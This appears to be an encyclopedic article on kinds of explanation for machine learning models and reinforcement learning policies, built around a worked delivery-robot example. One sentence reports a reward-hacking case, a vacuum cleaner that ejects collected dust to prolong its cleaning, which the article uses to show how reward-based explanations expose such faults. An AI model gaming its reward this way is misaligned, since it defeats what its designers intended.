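# Types of explanation for machine learning models and reinforcement learning policies

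## What a learned policy is and what explaining it means

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to make the decisions of automated systems understandable to people. Much of it concerns classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input, such as "refuse" to a loan application. Other systems act over time, such as those that drive vehicles, adjust medical treatment or play games, and each action changes the situation for the next choice. Many of these systems are trained with reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a program learns through trial and error which actions earn reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, which is often encoded in a neural network in a form nobody can read. People still want to know what the system did, why, and what it would have done in other circumstances, and researchers classify explanations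 by which of these questions they answer.

### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes decisions and interacts in steps with an environment, which is everything outside the agent that it deals with. At each step, the environment is in some *state*, which consists of features such as a location or a battery level. The agent picks an *action*, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) calls the state, action, reward and next state of one step a *transition*. Transitions can be random, so the same action in the same state can lead to different results.

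The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting therefore favours earning rewards sooner. It is optional in tasks with a known end.

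A *policy* is the rule a reinforcement learning agent has learned for choosing an action in each state. It can specify a single action for each state or give each action a probability. Comparing actions requires the *action value*, Q(s,a), which is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. "Expected" here means averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A policy can be derived from the action values by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

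The agent usually has to estimate these values from experience. A widely used method, Q-learning, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every transition:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and α is a small step size. Each correction moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the highest value the agent now expects from the new state. The agent learns from these rewards without being told which action was right. Other methods adjust the policy directly without estimating action values, so anyone who wants to explain such a policy by citing those values must get them from somewhere else.

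### A delivery robot

A small example makes the definitions concrete. A robot has to deliver a parcel, and its state has two features: the floor is wet or dry, and the battery holds enough charge for 10 steps or for 4. That gives four states, written wet/10, dry/10, wet/4 and dry/4. The robot has two actions, each of them a route that it follows to the end:

- Short takes 2 steps. On a wet floor the robot slips at the end with probability 0.2, and the delivery fails.
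- Long takes 6 steps and never ends in a slip. With charge for only 4 steps, though, the battery runs out after the fourth and the robot is stranded.

Every step costs 1 (a reward of −1), a delivery earns +10 and a slip costs 30. There is no discounting.

One choice determines the whole run, so each action value can be found by adding the expected rewards. Short is worth −2 + 10 = 8 on a dry floor and −2 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 0 on a wet floor. The charge doesn't affect either value, because the robot always has enough for 2 steps. On either floor, Long is worth −6 + 10 = 4 with charge for 10 steps and −4 with charge for 4.

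| State | Value of Short | Value of Long | Action the policy takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet/10 | 0 | 4 | Long |
| dry/10 | 8 | 4 | Short |
| wet/4 | 0 | −4 | Short |
| dry/4 | 8 | −4 | Short |

The policy therefore takes Short if the floor is dry or the charge is below 6, and Long otherwise. The running example, wet/10, is the only state in which it takes Long. In wet/4, the robot takes Short and accepts a one-in-five chance of slipping because Long is certain to strand it. Someone who saw only that run might conclude that the robot ignores the risk of slipping when it chooses a route.

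The robot can learn this without anyone telling it the figure 0.2. Suppose its estimate for Short at wet/10 starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. A run that ends in delivery returns 8 and raises the estimate to 0.8. If the next run ends in a slip, it returns −32 and the estimate drops to −2.48. After many runs the estimate settles near 0, though it still fluctuates slightly if the step size never shrinks.

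### How a policy differs from a classifier

A policy, like a classifier, takes in features and returns one output. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that techniques built for classifiers, such as maps that highlight the influential parts of an image, therefore carry over to single actions of an agent. For the robot at wet/10, such a technique would correctly show that the wet floor and the large charge both counted towards Long. It would leave out slips, deliveries and the length of the routes, which are most of what a person would want to know.

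One thing missing is time. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) observe that a classifier treats each input as a separate case, whereas an agent reaches a state only because of its earlier actions, and its reward may arrive many actions later. The first steps of Long and Short both bring the robot −1, so the immediate reward gives no reason to prefer either. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of an agent on a grid that must pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour, past squares of ice that carry a small risk of a large penalty. An explanation of why the agent moved right might cite the blue key it picked up earlier, the blue lock still some way ahead, or a preference for speed over safety, none of which is a fact about the square where it is standing.

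That third answer brings in the agent's goal. A classifier's goal is the correct label, and labelled examples show whether it succeeded. An agent maximises reward, which stands for what its designers wanted. Long is the better action at wet/10 only because the penalty for a slip is 30. With a penalty of 5, Short would be worth −2 + 8 − 1 = 5 in the same state and the robot would take it. An explanation that mentions only the floor and the charge therefore omits something the choice depends on. Dazeley and colleagues add that people who share a space with an agent do not automatically know its goal. The reward can also fail to match what the designers meant. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected to lengthen its cleaning time. "It is cleaning the room" would be a poor explanation of that behaviour, while an explanation that cited the reward would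 expose the fault.

An explanation of an action often has to account for random future events as well. On a wet floor, Short yields 8 in four runs out of five and −32 in the other, so its action value is 0, an average that no single run produces. A robot that took Short at wet/10 and got through would collect 8, twice what Long yields, but Long would still have been the better choice. One good or bad result is therefore weak evidence about the decision behind it. Classifiers also have to cope with noisy data, but an explanation of a label need not account for random future events.

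These two comparisons date from 2021 and 2022, when explainable reinforcement learning was a young field, but they rest on how the two kinds of learning work, which has not changed. Later work has made the contrast more exact. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates three things one might explain about an agent: its behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. In its example, a self-driving car follows the arrows on road signs and turns right at a junction where turning left would have led to the destination by an equally long route. The arrow explains the turn but does not affect the distance travelled. The mileage on the sign, which the car ignores, helps someone predict that distance. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to attribute influence to an agent's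 features often confused these three things and failed to explain outcomes, perhaps the aspect that most distinguishes agents from classifiers. The confusion arises easily with the robot, because on a wet floor its charge determines whether it takes Short but does not affect whether it then slips.

### Explanation as an answer

Philosophers call the thing being explained the *explanandum* and what explains it the *explanans*. The terms became common through Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who argued in 1948 that a scientific explanation is a sound argument in which the explanans contains a law of nature and the explanandum follows logically from the explanans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* covers the later history of this model. The robot's choice fits the model fairly well if the policy can stand in for the law, because the rule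 and the state wet/10 together imply that the robot takes Long.

A slip does not fit Hempel's later account of chance events, which required the explaining facts to make the event highly probable, because a wet floor makes a slip only 20 per cent likely. Everyday practice is more lenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes among its standard cases of explanation a police report that attributes a road accident to speed and ice. Explaining a policy's choice and explaining the outcome of that choice can therefore call for different standards, even within the same run.

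*The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) moved the emphasis from arguments to questions. It treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and the context determines what the question asks for, including which alternatives the asker has in mind. In an illustrative story, the owner of a country house explains the long shadow on the terrace by the height of a tower. A housemaid explains the height of the tower by the shadow, which the owner had wanted to fall on exactly that spot. Either explanation may be the right one to give, depending on what the listener asked. Likewise, when asking why the robot took Long, an engineer may want the two action values, while the person waiting for the parcel would like to hear about the floor.

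Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this definition into research on automated systems. Miller focuses mainly on why-questions and causes, but allows that explanations also answer questions about what happened and how. "Why" is ambiguous, as Miller notes with an example from Daniel Dennett. We explain why planets are round by describing a physical process, but we explain why ball bearings are round by saying what the roundness is for. Both kinds of answer apply to a learned policy. The robot took Long because its estimate for Long was higher, and also in order to avoid a slip. The purpose in the second answer comes from the rewards that the designers set, so the answer doesn't depend on any assumption about the robot's mind.

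More recent definitions are wider still. *GFGE* (2026) treats an explanation as both a process and a product. The product responds to a question, which may be about why something happened, what would happen in an imagined case, which changes are feasible, or how the system behaves in general. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as information that contributes to a person's understanding of an explanandum (the thing being explained) in some context. This is awkward because the same true statement could be an explanation for one reader but not for another. It seems cleaner to define an explanation as an answer to a question about the decision-maker, and to use experiments to find out whether the answer helps anybody.

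On that definition, the explanandum at wet/10 is that the robot took Long. One explanans is that the floor was wet and the robot had enough charge for the longer route. Another is that Long was worth 4 and Short 0. Both are true, and they suit different askers. The terms fit slightly less well when someone asks what the robot would do on a dry floor, because the thing to explain has not happened. The answer, that it would take Short, still tells the asker something about the policy.

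Two further distinctions apply whichever of these questions an explanation answers. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) adapts them from work on classifiers to reinforcement learning, and they remain in common use. A *local* explanation concerns one decision, while a *global* explanation concerns the policy's behaviour as a whole. An explanation is *built-in*, or intrinsic, when people can read the policy itself, for example because it is a short list of rules. It is *after-the-fact*, or post-hoc, when a separate method produces it after training.

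The scheme is usable but far from complete. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, finds no agreement on how to classify them, and sorts them first by what they explain: a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. A sequence falls between local and global, and has no obvious counterpart in classifiers, whose inputs are separate. One rule can also provide both global and local explanations. The robot's one-sentence rule is a global, built-in explanation of its policy, and applying it to wet/10 gives a local one. If a neural network encoded the same four choices, the robot's behaviour would be identical, but both explanations would have to come from an after-the-fact method.

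## The questions an explanation can answer

### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

Researchers classified explanations by the question they answered long before they tried to explain learned policies. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, advised doctors on infections by applying if-then rules from medical experts, and it prompted the doctor for the facts those rules required. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule behind the program's latest prompt. The rule was shown in the programming language LISP, and the team realised that an English version would partly justify the prompt to a doctor. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added another, HOW.

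In MYCIN, the words WHY and HOW had slightly different meanings from their present ones. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program replies that the fact will help to determine the category of the organism. It has already established the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen, so an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence for one family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up a level in the reasoning, and the program replies that it needs the category to identify the organism. HOW moves down a level, letting the doctor pick an established fact and ask how the program reached it. The program then cites a rule or, in the case of the stain, replies that the doctor supplied the answer.

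Users therefore entered WHY to ask what a piece of information was for. They entered HOW to ask for the grounds of a conclusion, which most later lists would class as a "why" question. A user could give both commands to the robot as it sets out on Long. The robot would answer a WHY about the first step by saying that the step is part of a delivery that avoids a slip. It would answer a HOW about the choice of route by giving the rule and the two facts that satisfied it, a wet floor and enough charge.

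Scott and colleagues list nine basic kinds of explanation that such a system should offer, including how it used a piece of information, what it decided about a subproblem and why it failed to make a certain decision. MYCIN could explain a missing decision because it kept a record of the rules it had tried and why each had failed. It found the rules that would have led to that decision and reported what had blocked them. The same method works for the robot. Short requires a dry floor or a charge below 6, and neither condition holds at wet/10. None of the nine kinds covers an imagined case, such as what the program would conclude from a different test result.

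When project members reviewed some of MYCIN's poor answers in 1979 and 1980, they found that a simple question could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come up before. They also found that the program could cite a rule but not explain why the rule's conclusion followed from its conditions. The robot's one-sentence rule has the same gap, because it mentions the wet floor but not the slips that make a wet floor matter.

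### From intelligibility to eight types

The next lists came out of research on *context-aware* systems, which sense their surroundings and act on what they infer, for instance by redirecting phone calls as a person moves between offices. In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), Bellotti and Edwards argued that such systems cannot simply act on people's behalf, because no sensor reliably picks up intentions or relationships. Users have to be able to step in, so a system must be able to show them what information it has, how it got that information and what it is doing in response. Bellotti and Edwards call this *intelligibility*. For example, if a room is hot and the thermostat setting is reasonable, someone who can read the setting and knows roughly how a thermostat works can tell that the air conditioning has failed. To be intelligible in this sense, the robot would have to display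 the floor and the charge, the sensors that reported them and the route it is following.

Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami described intelligibility in terms of five questions in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009). Users might ask what the system did, why it did that, why it didn't do something else, what it would do if something changed, and how to get it to do something else in the current situation.

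They grouped the five questions using two gaps that the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described between a person and a system. The *gulf of evaluation* is the difficulty of working out what the system has done and how that relates to what the person wanted. The *gulf of execution* is the difficulty of finding out what to do to get the desired result. Answers to what, why and why-not questions help with evaluation, and answers to what-if and how-to questions help with execution.

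This division groups questions by the purpose they usually serve, but the same answer can serve different purposes for different people. A cleaner who learns that the robot would take Short on a dry floor can mop up the water, while the person waiting for the parcel can only use that answer to check an idea about how the robot chooses. A why-not answer such as "because the floor was wet" can also hint at what to change.

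Lim and Dey then collected people's questions about imagined applications. *Toolkit to Support Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2010) presents their software, which generates eight types of explanation. The table defines each type and gives an answer for the robot at wet/10. In a why-not question, the alternative to what happened is called the *foil*, which here is Short.

| Type | What the answer provides | The robot at wet/10 |
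|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The information the system uses | The condition of the floor and the battery charge |
| Outputs | The results the system can produce | Short or Long |
| What | The result it did produce | It took Long. |
| What if | The result it would produce from inputs that the asker specifies | On a dry floor with the same charge, it would take Short. |
| Why | Why the actual inputs led to the actual result | The floor was wet and the charge was enough for Long. |
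| Why not | Why the actual inputs did not lead to the foil | Short requires a dry floor or a charge below 6, and neither condition held. |
| How to | The conditions that would produce a result the asker names | For Short, dry the floor or run the charge down below 6. |
| Certainty | How sure the system is of its result | It takes Long on every run from this state. |

The Inputs and Outputs answers stay the same from run to run, but the What answer can change. The Certainty answer is less informative than it looks, because a policy that always takes the same action in a state may still rest on poor estimates of the action values. Neither fact is enough to calculate the chance of a successful delivery.

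The eight types leave out several things that users might want to know. *Control* covers how to change the system's own settings. For the robot, this might mean reducing the penalty for a slip and retraining it, rather than drying the floor. *Situation* covers what is going on around the system beyond the inputs it uses, such as who spilled the water. *History* covers what happened earlier. It matters little for the robot, which makes one choice per run, but more for an agent whose reasons depend on events several actions earlier. *Provenance* covers where a piece of information came from, such as the sensor that reported a wet floor. Bellotti and Edwards had already asked for this, wanting systems to show how they got their information.

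### Two later lists

In 2020 two groups drew up lists of explanation types for machine learning in general, though mainly with classifiers in mind. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems*, describe six types: "how", "why", "why not", "what if", "how to" and "what else". "How", which is not in the toolkit, explains how the whole model works. "What if" is broader than before because it includes changes to the model's parameters as well as its inputs. The survey has no separate types for "inputs", "outputs", "what" or "certainty".

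"What else" is an odd member of the list because it describes a form of answer more than a distinct question. The answer consists of similar cases from the training data that led to the same or a similar output. At wet/10 there would be little to show, because the robot takes Long in no other state and the only similar cases would be earlier runs from wet/10 itself. Mohseni and colleagues warn that examples can also mislead when the training data are unevenly distributed. That could easily happen with a reinforcement learning agent, because its own choices during training determine which states it visits often.

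Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, worked in the opposite direction, reviewing the available methods for explaining opaque models and identifying which user questions each could answer. (The third author is Sarah Miller, not Tim Miller.) They took *how*, *why*, *why not* and *what if* from Lim and Dey's research and added two questions that the methods could also answer, which they named *how to be that* and *how to still be this*. The first is about which changes, usually the smallest, would lead to a different prediction that the asker specifies. The second is about how much can change, usually at most, while the prediction stays the same. Three more categories, for input, output and performance, brought their *question bank* to nine.

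"How to be that" is Lim and Dey's how-to question renamed, but "how to still be this" is new. If the robot is at dry/10, its charge can drop to 4 and it will still take Short. At wet/10, changing either feature changes the action. The why answers, "the floor was dry" and "the floor was wet and the charge was enough for Long", don't directly show how stable each choice is.

Some of the question bank's labels resemble Lim and Dey's but have different meanings. Lim and Dey's "inputs" are the information behind a decision, whereas the bank's "input" is the data from which the model learned. For the robot, that would be its training runs, including how many took place on a wet floor. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), a later paper that uses the bank, renames the category "data", which removes the confusion. It also lists uncertainty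 about a single prediction under "performance", along with accuracy measures for the whole model. It places a question about a patient's predicted risk under "output", and this question is roughly what Lim and Dey would call a "what" question.

| What the asker wants to know | Toolkit (2010) | Survey (2020) | Question bank (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What information the decision uses | Inputs | – | – |
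| What the system can produce | Outputs | – | Output |
| What it did produce | What | – | Output |
| How it works in general | – | How | How |
| Why it produced this result | Why | Why | Why |
| Why it did not produce another | Why not | Why not | Why not |
| What it would do in another case | What if | What if | What if |
| How to get another result | How to | How to | How to be that |
| What can change without altering the result | – | – | How to still be this |
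| Which similar cases had similar results | – | What else | – |
| How sure or how accurate it is | Certainty | – | Performance |
| What data it learned from | – | – | Input |

Despite the dash, the question bank does cover similar cases. Liao and colleagues treat examples as one way to answer "why" and "how to still be this", which seems the better place for them.

They tested the bank in interviews with 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM, who recalled or anticipated questions from users of their products. Of the 170 questions, 124 fitted one of the nine categories. Another 22 were too specific to one product to count as gaps in the scheme. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system changes over time, what a term means and what happened to other users. The interviews covered one company and did not include end users, so these figures give only a rough idea of the bank's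 coverage.

Assigning a question to a category can also hide an ambiguity. One project in the 2021 paper involved a system that predicts patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospital admission. A participant wanted to know whether a patient's care could be adjusted, and Liao and colleagues classified this as "how to be that", with lower risk as the target. But the participant was asking about the patient, and a change that lowers the predicted risk need not make the patient healthier. A similar ambiguity arises for the robot at wet/4. Only charging the battery would make it take Long, but either charging the battery or drying the floor would prevent a slip, because Short is safe on a dry floor. Someone asking a how-to question about a policy therefore has to specify whether they want a different action or a different outcome.

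These lists are old by the standards of machine learning, but the definition of explanation in *GFGE* (2026) still covers several of their questions.

### Ordering questions by the reasoning they need

Miller sorts questions into three classes according to the kind of reasoning that answers them. The scheme adapts the Ladder of Causation, a ranking of causal questions by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie:

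- What-questions, such as "What event happened?", need *association*, which means inferring from the observed events which unobserved ones could also have occurred.
- How-questions, such as "How did that event happen?", need *intervention*. The explainer simulates a change in the situation to see whether the event still happens, and so finds the causes whose removal would prevent it. Miller files what-if questions here.
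- Why-questions need *counterfactual* reasoning, in which the explainer undoes events that did happen and simulates others in their place.

Miller considers why-questions the most demanding, because they also require association and intervention.

The robot example shows where this ordering helps. Suppose someone at the destination knows the policy and sees only that the robot arrived after 6 steps. Association is enough to infer that the robot must have taken Long, and that the floor was wet and the battery had charge for 10 steps, because the policy gives Long only at wet/10. Explaining why the robot took Long requires intervention. The policy gives Short if the floor is changed to dry or the charge is changed to 4, so removing either condition would have prevented the choice of Long.

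The question of why the robot took Long is no harder to answer for this policy, because the policy always returns the same action for the same state. Changing the wet floor to dry in yesterday's run therefore gives the same result as testing the policy on a dry floor today, so intervention and counterfactual reasoning give the same answer about the choice.

Intervention and counterfactual reasoning give different answers when the question is about an outcome that involves chance. Suppose the robot started at wet/4, took Short and slipped. Would it have slipped if it had had charge for 10 steps and had still taken Short? Intervention runs a new simulation of Short on a wet floor, which produces a slip with probability 0.2, whatever the charge. Counterfactual reasoning considers the original run and gives the answer yes. The charge has no effect on slipping, so if everything else had been the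 same, including whatever made the wheels lose their grip, the robot would have slipped again. To reach this answer, the explainer has to assume which chance events in the run would have stayed the same, and can't get that assumption from the policy or the slip probability.

Miller's ordering is therefore more useful for explaining outcomes than for explaining the choices of a policy that has no randomness of its own. It also doesn't measure how much work an answer takes. A what-if question about a large neural network may require running it once on the altered input, while a how-to question may require searching through many altered inputs, even though each test in that search is the same kind of intervention.

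### One word for several questions

The word "how" has at least four meanings in these works. In MYCIN, HOW is a request for the grounds for a single conclusion. In the survey and the question bank, "how" is a request for a general account of the model, which the 2021 paper calls "global how". Miller's how-questions are about what brought about a particular event. "How to" is a request for a change that would produce a result the asker wants.

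With only two actions, the general account and the recipe are easy to mix up. The robot's one-sentence rule fully answers "how does it choose?" and also contains every possible recipe for Short. But someone who asks how to get the robot to take Short at wet/10 wants a change from that state, preferably a practical one. Drying the floor would probably qualify. Draining the battery would also make the robot take Short, but few people would want to do that.

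The term "counterfactual" is more confusing because the sources use it for different questions. Mohseni and colleagues use it for how-to explanations and call why-not explanations "contrastive". Liao and colleagues use it for what-if questions and both of their how-to questions. Miller describes foils as counterfactual cases, which extends the term to why-not questions, and also uses it for the reasoning behind why-questions. Each use is defensible, since all of these questions involve something that did not happen.

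The questions differ in what the asker supplies and what the answer provides. In a what-if question, the asker supplies an altered state, such as dry/10, and the answer is an action, Short. In a how-to question, the asker supplies the action, Short, and the answer is an altered state, such as dry/10. In a why-not question, the asker supplies the foil, Short, keeping the state at wet/10, and the answer is a reason the policy took Long instead.

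The term *counterfactual state* is narrower than any of these uses of "counterfactual". It means an altered state, usually close to the actual one, in which the policy would choose a different action. For the robot at wet/10, dry/10 is such a state. It answers the how-to question and can also form part of a why-not answer, so the two types are hard to separate in practice. The guide to methods in the 2021 paper recommends answering both "why not" and "how to be that" by describing the changes that would produce the alternative prediction. The two answers don't overlap when the why-not answer cites action values. The values of 0 for Short and 4 for Long explain why the robot did not take Short, but not how to get it to do so.

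## Model-independent and model-dependent explanations

Anyone who can run the robot can find out what it would do on a dry floor, regardless of how its program works, but finding out why it took Long seems to require examining the program. Lim and Dey used this distinction to divide the toolkit's eight types of explanation. Inputs, outputs, what and what if are *model-independent* because their definitions do not depend on how the *decision model*, the mechanism that turns inputs into an output, reaches its result. Why, why not, how to and certainty are *model-dependent* because they concern the mechanism, and their form therefore varies with it.

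Lim and Dey divided explanations this way because their toolkit had to explain systems built in several different ways. Any system that maps inputs to outputs has a list of inputs, a list of possible outputs and a current output. A program answers a what-if question by running the system on the inputs the user supplies, and the same code works for a rule set and a neural network. Answers to why questions have no common form. For a rule set, the answer is the set of conditions that the inputs met, while for a model that combines probabilities, it is a list of numbers. Lim and Dey therefore needed different algorithms for different kinds of decision model.

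### Rules and decision trees

For rules, the toolkit writes the conditions for each result as an OR of ANDs, which logicians call disjunctive normal form. Each AND is a list of conditions that must all hold, and the OR means that any one of the lists is enough. The robot's rule becomes:

- Short: (floor dry) OR (charge below 6)
- Long: (floor wet AND charge at least 6)

A why answer gives the list of conditions that the actual inputs satisfied. At wet/10, this is "floor wet AND charge at least 6". A why-not answer gives the conditions in the foil's lists that failed. At wet/10, with Short as the foil, these are "floor dry" and "charge below 6". A how-to answer gives every list for the target, so for Short it is "floor dry" or "charge below 6".

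The last two answers contain the same conditions, and Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019) remark in *Why these Explanations?* that why-not explanations of this kind are essentially how-to explanations. The two can still differ when some conditions are already met. If someone asks at wet/4 why the robot did not take Long, the only unmet condition is "charge at least 6", because the floor is already wet. The how-to answer for Long gives both conditions. Someone who saw only the unmet one might dry the floor while the battery charges, not knowing that Long also requires a wet floor.

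A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in a result. Each path through the tree is an AND, and the paths that end in the same result form an OR, so the same algorithms apply. But the order of the tests affects the answers. Suppose a tree for the robot tests the floor first and tests the charge only if the floor is wet. At wet/4, the satisfied path is "floor wet AND charge below 6". This answer lists the wet floor among the reasons for taking Short, although a wet floor only counts against Short and the low charge is enough by itself. A tree that tests the charge first has the same fault at dry/10, where the path to Short includes "charge at least 6".

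Every tree for this policy has this problem. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that if a result occurs whenever at least one of *m* yes-or-no conditions holds, every tree that represents it correctly has a path with *m* conditions where one would be enough. Short is such a result, with *m* = 2.

They also found redundant conditions in most of the example trees in textbooks and surveys. Even in published trees from algorithms designed to produce the best small tree, 55 to 75 per cent of paths contained some redundancy. On one of these paths, three of the five features were unnecessary. In some trees learned from more complex data, a path had over seven times as many redundant features as necessary ones.

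Removing the redundant conditions takes little computation. The algorithm drops each condition in turn and restores it if the remaining conditions would allow a different result. At wet/4, dropping "floor wet" leaves "charge below 6", which still guarantees Short, so "floor wet" stays out. Dropping "charge below 6" as well would allow Long, so the algorithm restores it. The toolkit's satisfied path is always sufficient for the result, but it may include conditions that made no difference.

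### Naive Bayes

A naive Bayes classifier has no path to trace. It estimates from training data how often each feature value occurs with each result, and combines these estimates as if the features were independent of one another once the result is known. For such a model, the toolkit explains a result by adding up the evidence from each feature. With *y* for the result, *y*′ for the alternative and *xᵢ* for the value of feature *i*, the sum is:

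log [P(y|x) / P(y′|x)] = log [P(y) / P(y′)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ|y) / P(xᵢ|y′)]

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of *y* against *y*′ given the inputs. The first term on the right is the logarithm of the odds before seeing the inputs. Each further term compares how common the observed value is under *y* and under *y*′, and is positive if the value favours *y*. Statisticians call this quantity the *weight of evidence*, and *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) builds a general framework for explaining predictions on it.

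The robot's policy can take this form too. Suppose someone trains a naive Bayes classifier on the four states, counting each of them once. The policy takes Long in one state and Short in three, so the starting odds of Long are 1 to 3. The floor is wet in the only Long state but in just one of the three Short states, so a wet floor multiplies the odds by 3. A charge of 10 does the same for the same reason. In natural logarithms, the sum at wet/10 is:

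−1.10 + 1.10 + 1.10 = 1.10

This corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75, so the classifier chooses Long. In each of the other three states, at least one feature has a value that never occurs with Long, and the classifier chooses Short. It therefore picks the same action as the rule in every state.

The two decision models give the same answers to every what and what-if question but differ on other questions. The rules explain the action at wet/10 by two conditions that are jointly sufficient. Naive Bayes explains it by two equal contributions that together outweigh a prior that favours Short. The action is certain under the rules, whereas the classifier gives it a probability of 75 per cent. That figure results from how the classifier combines its counts and is unrelated to the chance of a slip.

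Lim and colleagues note that weights of evidence are not particularly useful for how-to questions. The weights describe the features' actual values, while a how-to question is about other values. In the example, drying the floor would replace the wet floor's weight of 1.10 with the weight for a dry floor, which is minus infinity because a dry floor never occurs with Long. Someone who wanted the robot to take Short and only subtracted the 1.10 would wrongly expect a tie. (Designers usually add a small number to every count to avoid infinite weights.)

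The toolkit dates from 2010, but its measure for naive Bayes, the weight of evidence, is still in use. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) describes it as one of the most widely used indicators of a feature's importance in these classifiers. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses it to assess explanations from other methods. Most learned policies, however, are neural networks, which have neither readable paths nor a simple sum over features. Researchers have developed other methods to explain them, and describe these methods in terms confusingly similar to Lim and Dey's.

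### Three similar distinctions

*Model-agnostic* and *model-specific* describe methods, whereas Lim and Dey's terms describe types of explanation. According to *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a model-specific method is limited to certain classes of model, while a model-agnostic method works on any trained machine learning model. Reading the weights of a linear regression is model-specific. Saulières applies the distinction to reinforcement learning, where a model-specific method depends on one type of policy, such as a particular kind of network. A model-agnostic method treats the agent as a black box and works from its observed behaviour or from an imitation of it.

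The type of question an explanation answers, such as why or what-if, does not determine whether the explanation is model-independent or model-dependent. Mohseni and colleagues point out that either kind of method can produce why explanations. A what-if question can also have a model-dependent answer. For example, someone can read the robot's rule to see what happens on a dry floor without running the robot.

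A model-agnostic method makes no assumptions about the policy, but it can still need control over the simulated environment. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) applies methods that it calls "completely model-agnostic" to an agent that moves bikes between stations in a simulation. The researchers first had to modify the simulation so that states had the same format during training and explanation. They also had to split each action into a source station, a target station and a number of bikes. The explanation software needed this because it tries out different actions from the same earlier state.

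In *model-based* and *model-free* reinforcement learning, "model" means an *environment model*, a description or simulator of how the world responds to actions. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, describe a simple way to build one. The agent tries each action many times in each state and records how often each next state follows and the average reward. If the robot tried Short on a wet floor 100 times and slipped 20 times, the estimated chance of a slip in its environment model would be 0.2. The robot could calculate its policy from such figures. Q-learning is model-free because it corrects its estimates of the action values directly, without an environment model.

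This distinction concerns training. The robot could learn the same four choices either way, and an explanation based on its rule would be the same. The distinction matters for explanation mainly because a model-based agent already has an environment model that can help answer questions about consequences. Mishra and colleagues call their explanation system, PolicyExplainer, "model-independent", meaning that it supports both kinds of training. In Lim and Dey's sense, however, two of the three questions it answers, why and why not, are model-dependent.

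The distinction between built-in and after-the-fact explanations is also separate from Lim and Dey's. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an interpretability textbook, explains that after-the-fact methods can be model-agnostic or model-specific. A built-in explanation, however, is always tied to the form of the policy. The "why" answers that the toolkit's algorithm takes from the robot's rule are both built-in and model-dependent.

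### Testing the division

One way to test Lim and Dey's division is to replace the decision model with another that behaves identically and check whether the correct answer to a question changes. The rule, the two trees and the naive Bayes classifier all choose the same actions. The answers to inputs, outputs, what and what-if questions stay the same whichever of them controls the robot. The answers to why questions change, and so does the certainty of the choice. These results match the division so far.

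Sources disagree about how-to questions. Mohseni and colleagues class how-to techniques as model-agnostic because the explanation doesn't include the model's structure or internal values. Lim and Dey class how-to explanations as model-dependent, which fits the way their toolkit reads the answer off the decision model. Mohseni and colleagues seem right about the content of the answer. The robot takes Short in dry/10, wet/4 and dry/4 under all four decision models, so the changes that would make it take Short at wet/10 are always the same. The models differ only in how the answer is worded and how much work it takes to find. Why-not questions can have either kind of explanation, because a list of unmet conditions depends on the decision model but a counterfactual state does not.

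*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains a policy's action in a given state without inspecting the policy's internals. It searches the surrounding states and returns the connected region in which the action stays the same, along with the set of smallest changes that would alter the action. If neighbouring states differ in one feature, the region around dry/10 consists of dry/10, dry/4 and wet/4, and the smallest change that alters the action is to wet the floor. At wet/10, changing either feature changes the action, so the region contains only that state. The search is exact, but it applies to environments with discrete states, and each extra feature multiplies the number of states that might need checking.

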